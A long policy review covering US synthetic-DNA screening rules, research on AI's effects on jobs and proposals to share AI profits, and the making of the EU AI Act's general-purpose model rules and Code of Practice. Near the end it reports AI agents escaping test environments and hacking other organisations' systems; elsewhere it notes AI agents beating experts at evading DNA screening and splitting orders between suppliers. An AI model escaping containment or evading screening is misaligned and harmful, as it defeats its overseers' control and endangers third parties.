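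In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework requiring recipients of federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders. The requirement was to start on 26 April 2025, with stricter rules from October 2026. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, as *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* recounts. They missed the deadline, and in mid-2026 the US still had no working mandate.

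The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's requirements. People with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) and report suspicious ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test whether the screening works. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

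The policy is stricter than the framework it replaced, but it leaves a large gap because it binds only buyers who take federal money, which a lone attacker doesn't need. Suppliers that serve both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy therefore protects against a lone attacker only if the attacker's supplier happens to screen.

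*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* article, reports other weaknesses that specialists found. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could divide an order between suppliers to avoid detection. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a natural pandemic too. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do its part.

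The delay is odd because few people oppose screening. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American companies that make DNA also signed. They have a commercial reason to want a requirement, since companies that screen voluntarily compete with others that avoid the expense. AI companies may also favor screening because another industry would do most of the work.

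Mehta and Hopkins blame problems within government for the delay. The screening framework came from Biden's order on AI, so its status became uncertain when Trump revoked the order. Staff and budget cuts held up biosecurity work at the health department, and Congress has been passing very few bills, even ones with support from both parties. Reliable ways to test whether a supplier's screening works are also only now emerging, and a mandate does little good without them. All of these explanations are plausible, but the change of administration best explains the delay after April 2025, when a rule was about to take effect.

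AI also makes screening technically harder. Screening that relies on lists of known sequences may miss new ones that AI designs. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median expert on tasks that involved evading screening. These are good reasons for NIST to keep testing screening tools after approving them.

Attackers could also order from abroad. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, find that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide publicly show that they screen. The EU is considering a screening requirement for every company that sells synthetic DNA there and is expected to adopt it in 2027, while Britain has only voluntary guidance. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule covering the entire American market could reach about half of the world's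 orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there.

Researchers can't publish everything they learn about these gaps. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work and helped pay for the laboratory trial, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) also want attackers to stay unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Legislators may therefore have to act on evidence that the public can't see.

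Two bills in Congress would go further than the November policy. The Senate version, from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require every supplier that sells to American customers to conduct screening, and would use audits and simulated attacks to check that it works, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in 2027. Both bills will lapse unless Congress acts before the current session ends in January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

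## AI and employment

Economists were studying how machines change work long before AI governance was a field. Their standard approach treats a job as a set of tasks. A new technology takes over some tasks, helps with others and creates new ones. Earlier studies using this approach found that automation mostly displaced people who did routine work, which widened wage inequality in the US.

Labour economists could start with existing data from O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in 1,016 occupations. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, needed a laboratory and 153 participants to find out whether AI helps novices with biology.

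### Which tasks AI could speed up

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) uses the O*NET database to estimate how much American work large language models could speed up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The second "GPTs" in the title stands for "general-purpose technologies", such as the steam engine, which eventually affect most of the economy.

The database lists 19,265 tasks. Human annotators and GPT-4 separately applied three ratings:

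- E0 (no exposure): a language model would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
- E1 (direct exposure): a person using a chatbot such as ChatGPT could do the task equally well in half the time or less.
- E2 (exposure through software): a chatbot alone wouldn't halve the time, but software that developers could build around the model would.

The researchers admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They set it high partly because they expected real savings to be smaller than the annotators' estimates.

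They then worked out what share of each occupation's tasks had each rating, counting core tasks twice as much as supplementary ones. This gives three measures of exposure:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

The lowest measure of exposure, α, assumes that nobody builds extra software, and the highest, ζ, assumes that developers build all of it. The middle measure, β, gives half weight to tasks that need extra software (E2), because building it would take further investment. By the human ratings, the average occupation scores 14% on α, 30% on β and 46% on ζ.

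The study's best-known result, which uses β, is that about 19% of American workers are in occupations where at least half of the tasks are exposed. The figure is 3% on α and 49% on ζ, so most of the estimated effect depends on software that largely didn't exist in 2023. Unlike earlier automation, language models affect well-paid jobs more, especially those that involve a lot of writing or programming.

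The ratings of individual tasks are not very reliable. GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on about 81% of tasks when judging whether a chatbot alone would halve the time a task takes. But both rated about 85% of tasks as not qualifying, so random ratings in those proportions would have agreed on about 75%. Agreement was much better for whole occupations when the ratings included software. The annotators knew language models well but had little experience of most of the jobs. They were also judging the models of 2023, so many tasks they rated E0 (no exposure) may now count as exposed.

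### Why exposure isn't job loss

The following invented ratings are for a claims clerk at an insurance company who works 40 hours a week:

| Task | Type | Rating | Weight | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters explaining decisions | Core | E1 | 2 | 6 |
| Check claims against the policy | Core | E2 | 2 | 8 |
| Enter claims in the company's database | Core | E2 | 2 | 5 |
| Interview claimants | Core | E0 | 2 | 16 |
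| Summarise new rules for colleagues | Supplementary | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visit damaged property | Supplementary | E0 | 1 | 4 |

The weights add up to 10. E1 tasks have a weight of 3 and E2 tasks have a weight of 4, so α is 30%, β is 50% and ζ is 70%.

ζ counts tasks rather than hours, so a ζ of 70% doesn't mean that AI can do 70% of the clerk's job. The exposed tasks take up only 20 hours of the week because interviews, which aren't exposed, are slow. If AI halves the time for all the exposed tasks, the clerk saves ten hours, or a quarter of the week.

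If AI let 15 claims clerks do the work of 20, an insurer with 20 clerks could cut five jobs, or keep them all and answer customers faster. It would still need all 20 if the number of claims rose by a third, but that is unlikely because cheaper claims processing doesn't cause more accidents. In contrast, customers might buy much more software or legal advice if the price fell, and those industries could end up employing more people.

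Eloundou and colleagues deliberately use a measure of exposure that doesn't distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, or predict when companies will adopt AI. Daniel Rock, one of the four researchers, discusses the difference between exposure and automation with Benzell and Fradkin in the interview *What can we learn from AI exposure*. Laws and habits also affect adoption, for example where people expect a human to make the decision.

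*Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025) applies the scores to companies, using data on how many people each one employs in each occupation. Across 7,894 publicly traded American firms, language models alone could speed up an average of about 17% of workers' tasks, or about 47% if companies partly integrate the models into other software. Firms with more technology workers tend to be more exposed. The scores are based on a company's mix of occupations rather than its use of AI, so two insurers with the same mix of staff get the same score even if only one has bought any AI.

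GovAI grew out of macro-strategy research but now does labour economics. Its publication list includes *Extending “GPTs Are GPTs” to Firms*, whose method and data come from economics.

### What has happened to jobs so far

If two of an insurer's 20 clerks leave each year and it doesn't replace them, it will be down to 15 in two and a half years without dismissing anyone. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, suggests that something like this is happening across the US. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs.

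White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The estimated shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs combines this fall with about 800,000 jobs that would have been added if employment had followed its trend. The second figure would change if the trend were measured from a different starting year.

The report shows that white-collar work has done unusually badly, but it can't establish why. According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Its figures on job adverts point more directly to AI. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. But technology companies use a lot of AI and also hired heavily during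 the pandemic, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of AI from that of the end of the hiring boom.

Critics have also used timing to challenge a widely cited estimate that employment fell by 16% among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. According to *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026), Frank and co-authors found that the decline began in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and that nearly half of it had happened by June 2023. Companies could hardly have automated so many jobs that quickly. This is a strong objection to blaming AI for the whole decline, but AI could still have prolonged a decline that began for other reasons.

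*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment soon after graduation fell by five percentage points among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries. Tracking graduates captures people who never get the job they trained for, whom a count of layoffs would miss. However, a slump in the technology industry could produce much the same pattern.

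Most of these studies classify jobs by what AI could do. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) instead uses records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, used data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 to compare how pay and employment changed after 2023 in occupations that use Claude heavily and in those that don't. Real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the heavy-use occupations, but they detected no effect on employment. They conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay rather than cutting staff.

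The comparison assumes that pay in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. That is doubtful, because the estimated effect is largest among service workers (24.3%) and absent among top earners. Labour shortages after the pandemic had pushed up pay for low-wage service workers unusually fast, so a return to normal could look like an effect of AI. The usage data also cover only one company's model.

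Economists could learn more by tracking a company's staff before and after it adopts AI. But firms that have cut jobs have less reason to share their records, so the data would understate job losses from AI.

The evidence best supports a modest but uncertain effect on young people entering office work, and gives little sign of mass unemployment. The newest AI agents are too recent to have influenced this evidence much. In September 2026, Anthropic published scenarios for three levels of disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports the most striking figure in its title, with a horizon of four years. By the Burning Glass Institute's count, a loss of that size would be more than six million jobs, about four times the present gap.

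### What economists study and what governments ask about

*Mapping the Landscape of the Economics of AI Literature* (Hampton and colleagues, *Journal of Economic Surveys*) examines whether economists study what governments care about. It uses topic modelling, in which software groups documents by the words they share, to sort more than 4,600 papers on the economics of AI, then compares the topics with national AI strategies and laws from several regions.

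Research was concentrated on supply chains, labour markets and large language models. An earlier poster on the project, by Poquiz and Hampton (2025), in *Mapping the AI literature*, reported that the use of AI in human resources made up the largest share of published studies. The comparison with government documents found less research on:

- how to measure the economic growth that AI causes
- which industrial policies work
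- what risk-based AI rules, which are stricter for more dangerous uses, do to the economy
- how countries could govern AI together, and what it costs when their rules differ
- whether privacy laws reduce competition.

Differences in the available data easily explain some of these gaps. The O*NET database describes thousands of work tasks, but most risk-based AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. A count of papers is also a crude guide to what research governments need. A government's strategy can mention productivity often even if the government doesn't want more research on it. Labour markets are among the most studied topics, but economists still can't say how many jobs AI has eliminated.

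The gaps matter because, in Moës and Jeanmaire's map, applied findings become recommendations. A ministry deciding how strictly to regulate AI would learn a lot from this literature about who might lose work, but very little about what its own rules would cost.

Officials read the research directly. In New Zealand, the Ministry for Regulation's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises recent economic studies of productivity, jobs and inequality, and explicitly makes no claims about the country's AI policy. In testimony to the US Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, Heck used exposure scores to point out that half of the ten largest occupations with high exposure are "gateway" jobs, such as secretary or bookkeeper, from which people move up to better-paid work. If those jobs disappear, people who start at the bottom lose a way into the middle class.

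### Measurement, training and wage insurance

Government departments already collect employment statistics, pay for training and run unemployment insurance, but there is no agreement on whether AI has created a jobs emergency or what kind of emergency to expect. In biology, by contrast, AI companies and DNA manufacturers agreed on a remedy, but the US had no working mandate for it.

Better statistics are the easiest recommendation to accept, because they are useful whichever view of AI's effect on jobs turns out to be right. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) maps what American agencies already collect about AI at work. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that new kinds of work are hard to measure with the usual statistics, and suggests five ways to fill the gaps. GovAI has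 made proposals to the Department of Labor, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for more study of AI's effects on work. The White House also wants to track how AI changes the tasks within jobs, according to Work Shift's *FOMO on economic mobility*. Economists could use that data to check the guesses behind the exposure scores.

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report for the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans (between six and 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could move to a growing job with little or no retraining. Around 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate, so workers who learn the right skills on a course may still not be hired. Relaxing some of those requirements might help more people than offering another course.

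When people lose a job and take a lower-paid one, wage insurance pays them part of the difference for a limited time. If a clerk who earned $52,000 found work at $40,000, insurance covering half the gap would pay $6,000 a year. The US has offered a version to older workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Wage insurance encourages people to accept a new job quickly, and it suits the labor market McKinsey forecasts, in which most declining jobs are low-paid and most growing ones require more skills.

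However, wage insurance helps only people who have lost a job. If the Burning Glass Institute is right that companies are hiring fewer people, many of those affected are graduates with no previous wage to insure, who may need subsidised first jobs more than anything else. If Edlich and Slok are right, the workers affected still have their jobs but are paid less, so neither wage insurance nor retraining for a new occupation would help them much.

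### From the Windfall Clause to public stakes in AI companies

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, GovAI, 2019) proposes a form of profit-sharing in which AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to benefit humanity. The promise would apply only to profits that a company couldn't earn without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the threshold as a substantial fraction of the world's economic output, and presents the clause as a middle way between taxation and philanthropy. Even 1% of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, several times the largest annual profit any company has made.

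The clause's high threshold makes it cheap to sign, since a company gives up money only if it becomes richer than it could have expected. The threshold also means the clause does nothing for someone who loses a job to AI this year.

A windfall clause could also make a race to build transformative AI less dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* modelled whether companies would join one. In the model, companies benefited from joining in a wide range of scenarios, joined more often when the competition was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to leave after learning how capable their rivals were. No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause, so either the model leaves out something important or companies prefer to wait until they have to act.

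More recent proposals would give the public a stake in AI companies. Anthropic included national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policy options it published in October 2025. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would put a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies into a public fund. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). A first dividend of 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each person in the country. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that it thought would harm the public. Some of the money could also pay for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

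PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that President Trump has also expressed interest in public stakes. Biosecurity measures such as DNA-screening laws have never had this popular appeal, because they don't pay the public. But interest from both parties doesn't make the Sanders bill likely to pass. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), a congressional report warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, presumably because the government would be taking private property. The bill will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

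These plans probably resemble the Windfall Clause more because they address the same problem than because it influenced them, though the extent of its influence is unclear. O'Keefe went to work at OpenAI, so at least one company had someone who knew the idea well. But Alaska has paid residents a dividend from an oil fund since the 1980s, and a senator who has criticised corporate wealth for decades could have proposed taking some of it without the Oxford paper.

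The idea has also changed a great deal. The clause was voluntary, applied only to extraordinary profits and was meant to benefit everyone in the world, whereas the Sanders bill is compulsory, applies to companies as they are now and pays Americans. In the race model, a fund that owned half of every leading American company might reduce the rivalry between them, since it would gain whichever one succeeded, but it would give China no reason to be less afraid of losing.

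Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would rather use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services than send people cash, according to Irwin and Brown. His proposal fits the evidence on hiring better than a dividend does, because $1,000 a year doesn't give a graduate any work experience.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may like public ownership as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever its safety rules delayed a product.

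## General-purpose AI rules in the European Union

People who wanted the European Union to regulate general-purpose AI had to propose changes to specific articles of the AI Act while three institutions negotiated over the bill, whereas The Windfall Clause could be written without a particular country or statute in mind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each decide how to amend the draft. All three then settle on a common text in closed meetings called trilogues.

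### A law about uses of AI

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few, such as social scoring. Before selling "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, companies would have to show that the systems met certain standards. Most other systems would face few rules or none. The draft adapted its checks from EU product safety law, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

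That approach suits a product with a known purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, point out that the draft relied heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which helped determine whether it was high-risk. But a language model can write poems, mark essays or screen job applicants. The Commission at first saw no need even to define such systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated". The phrase comes from Council minutes quoted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels.

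Suppose a company with ten employees builds a recruitment tool on top of a large American model. Under the draft, the company would have to prove that the tool met the high-risk standards, including those for training data the company had never seen. The model's developer would have no such duty.

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had been commenting on the Act since August 2021. That November, the Council's first compromise text mentioned general-purpose systems only to classify them as having no intended purpose, which would have kept most of them outside the rules. In May 2022 the charity published *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which included four drafted articles that legislators could add to the Act. Under these articles, developers would have to meet the high-risk standards as far as possible and assess foreseeable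 misuse, and an outside body would check each system before it went on sale.

The charity's main argument came from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI. If the law exempted developers, the whole cost of compliance would fall on their customers, many of them small European firms that couldn't do the work. The paper also cites biased output, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It doesn't mention human extinction or loss of control, although extreme risks are a large part of why the charity works on AI. Leaving them out was sensible, since the draft Act was meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and legislators could accept the proposal without having a view on superintelligence.

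Companies argued that responsibility should lie with whoever puts a model to a risky use. Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". Microsoft wrote that nobody could comply with the high-risk requirements without knowing what a tool was for. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that OpenAI had made a similar case for GPT-3 in a September 2022 paper. The company replied that EU policymakers had asked for its views. The US government also warned the Council that the duties would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet.

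Microsoft had a point, since a developer can't measure how accurately a model screens job applicants if it doesn't know that anyone will use it for that. This is a reason not to apply the high-risk standards to models, but it doesn't rule out other duties for developers. They can still document their training data and test for dangerous abilities, which their customers usually can't do.

France proposed lighter requirements for general-purpose systems when it chaired the Council in 2022. Some governments welcomed them, and others wanted the Act not to cover these systems at all. In December the Council left the details for the Commission to settle after the Act had passed, which would have postponed them by at least a year and a half.

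### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Governments and campaigners had already been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year, but ChatGPT made postponement much harder to defend.

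In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of the Parliament recorded 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most in any month that year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Researchers lobbied too, and the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and others published a brief against exempting developers, signed by 57 people and organisations. Many signatories cared more about discrimination and corporate power than about catastrophes, but they wanted the same change to the law as the Future of Life Institute.

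The Parliament dropped the high-risk label in favour of separate duties for "foundation models". It took the term from a Stanford paper and largely followed the paper's definition of a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers would have to assess foreseeable risks, and those whose models generate content would also have to summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

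That autumn, trilogue negotiators considered stricter rules for the most capable models. RCG, a research group that studies global catastrophic risks, recommended a category of "frontier models", defined at first by computing power. It referred negotiators to an appendix in a 2023 paper by GovAI's Markus Anderljung and colleagues for more on the definition. Moës and Jeanmaire describe this kind of link between research and recommendation, though the referral doesn't show that negotiators read the appendix.

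Google lobbied against the stricter tier, while Microsoft was content with rules that applied only to the most capable models. France, which hoped the new company Mistral would build a European rival to ChatGPT, now opposed binding rules on foundation models, and Germany and Italy joined it. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks.

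Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the final rules badly watered down. They are weaker than the Parliament's version, but France, Germany and Italy had wanted no binding rules on these models.

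The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that advised the European Commission before it drafted the AI Act. He proposed "red lines" for AI that people can't understand or control, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory, nobody took the idea seriously. Less than five years later, negotiators were discussing models that "may not yet be fully understood".

### How safety frameworks became part of EU law

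The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves the method to a Code of Practice. The Code relies largely on the safety framework, which AI companies and researchers had developed for voluntary use.

Anthropic published the first one, called the "Responsible Scaling Policy", in September 2023. It defined AI safety levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle. A week later METR, which had advised Anthropic and was then called ARC Evals, proposed that all leading developers adopt such policies. Such a policy should state which abilities a company can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own versions.

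In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. No government could enforce this. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for three Chinese developers, including Z.ai, which had signed at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu.

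The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turned the idea into a procedure for the most capable models:

1. The company sets measurable tiers for each major risk, based mainly on what a model can do. For example, a model might enter a higher tier if it could help a novice make a biological weapon. At least one tier must be above the model's current level.
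2. The company describes the safeguards that each tier would need and estimates when it will reach the next one.
3. Before release, it tests the model and estimates the risk, leaving a safety margin in case the tests have missed something.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or withdraw the model, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again.
5. It sends its framework, and a report justifying the decision, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

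The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. It can also rewrite its framework, as all five companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had done or begun doing by 2025. But it now has to send the AI Office the full text of any change within five business days and explain the reasons, including when it lowers its standards after a competitor's release.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

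The idea appeared in the Code less than two years after it appeared in Anthropic's policy, and researchers have since taken it up again. METR based its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample that any developer can copy, mainly on the Code.

### Who wrote the Code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 organisations and individuals took part. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the Parliament, chaired the groups behind the safety chapter. Their six vice-chairs included Anka Reuel, who led the paper on open problems in technical AI governance, and Anderljung. Not all six were academics, as Anderljung was at GovAI, a non-profit. According to a GovAI list of event speakers, another vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was working on international policy at Anthropic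 by November 2025.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final version has 10. The third draft dropped the performance indicators included in the second.

The list of compulsory risks became shorter too. Companies must always assess four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier draft also included large-scale illegal discrimination, which a company now has to deal with under the Code only if its own analysis finds that it is a systemic risk.

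People who had worried mainly about discrimination therefore got less from the Code than those who had worried about catastrophes. The chairs' own views may have contributed, since Bengio has long warned about extreme risks, but the Act also limited what the chairs could do. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs explain that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination against job applicants is not specific to those models, because much weaker software can also cause it.

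### From a research paper to a rule on outside testing

One of the Code's provisions closely resembles a proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. AI companies' terms of use often forbid testing that exposes flaws, so a researcher who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice may lose their account or face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues asked companies for a legal promise not to sue people who test models in good faith, and a technical one not to suspend their accounts. Many software companies already promise not to sue people who look for security holes. GovAI researchers contributed to later work on how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems.

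Companies that sign the Code promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet five conditions, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. It must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to its most capable model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

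The paper probably influenced the Code, given the pairing of legal and technical protection. But the provision cites no source, and the drafters could have taken the idea directly from software security.

Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect anyone who does research in good faith, and considered companies' own access programmes a poor substitute for independence. The Code protects only evaluators whom the company has selected, although the company must publish its selection criteria. A critic whom the company turns down gets neither access nor protection. However, the selected evaluators get much better access than a safe harbour alone would have given them.

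RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft had a more visible influence on the Code. The Code mentions it by name, but only as an example of useful guidance, and companies don't have to reach any of RAND's five security levels. Each company decides which attackers its security should stop, as long as they include insiders and non-state outsiders.

### Enforcement since August 2026

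The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. These incidents could be an early test of the Commission's powers, which include requiring developers to hand over information about how they test and contain their models.

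Any action over these incidents may depend on the Act's definitions. The Act exempts models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests. Under the Code, both companies agreed to manage risks throughout development and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the Code only sets out a way to comply with the Act, so if the Act doesn't apply to a model in testing, the Commission can't rely on the Code instead.

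In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Its original draft of the Act was almost entirely about high-risk uses. The rules on general-purpose models, which it hadn't planned to include, took effect before the rules on those uses.

### Who had access to the Commission

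In a November 2023 report, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI so far that year between senior Commission officials and outside groups.

| Group | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 84 | 87% |
| Civil society | 12 | 12% |
| Academics and research institutes | 1 | 1% |

Google alone had ten meetings, nearly as many as all civil society groups together. Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group with a clear position on lobbying, but it used the Commission's disclosures, and reclassifying a few meetings wouldn't close a gap this large.

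The figures measure access to commissioners and their closest staff, which is only part of the process, and nobody counts how often officials read research papers. The Parliament was more open to researchers. According to Schyns, academics, think tanks and research institutes accounted for about 13% of the meetings on AI that its members had recorded by January 2023, and companies and trade associations for 56%. These numbers are less reliable because most members didn't have to report their meetings.

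Access also didn't give companies everything they asked for. Google had the most meetings but failed to stop the stricter tier for the most capable models. Researchers had more influence than the single academic meeting suggests, since the Parliament used Stanford's definition and the Commission later asked independent experts to draft the Code. GovAI staff also advised on the Act's scope through the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which a count of high-level meetings would probably miss.

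However, access probably mattered a lot for the details of the rules. During the trilogues, Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording for dozens of articles, in the same format the negotiators used. Few research groups had the resources to do that. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl later complained that large companies also had "structural advantages" in the drafting of the Code, as Agence Europe reported in *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

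### What a European recommendation needs

A general paper can argue that developers should manage the risks of powerful models. A proposal for EU law also has to specify the power the EU would use, whom the rule covers, why the burden is reasonable and who would enforce it. The Future of Life Institute's four articles covered most of this in 2022, but the EU eventually chose different answers:

| | Future of Life Institute's proposal, 2022 | The Act and the Code |
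|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New articles in the draft Act | Mainly the EU's power to harmonise its single market |
| Definition | A system with "generally applicable functions" and several possible purposes | A model with "significant generality" that can do many distinct tasks |
| Proportionality | Moves costs from hundreds of small firms to a few large developers | Basic duties for all, and heavier ones for the most capable models |
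| Enforcing body | An outside assessor, before sale | The AI Office |

The Act's legal basis limits what a recommendation can achieve. The Act is a single-market law, so it is best suited to products that companies sell. Macro-strategy researchers also worry about models that a company never sells but uses to speed up its own research, and the Act is harder to apply to these. The Code's drafters were even more constrained, because they had to tie each commitment to articles of the Act.

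Who has to comply with the rules depends on how general-purpose AI is defined. The Future of Life Institute illustrated its definition with a system that can recognise both skin cancer and potholes, but didn't specify how many tasks make a system general-purpose. The final definition is also vague, and Gstrein and colleagues expect it to need more interpretation. The compute threshold is easier to apply, but can cover too many models.

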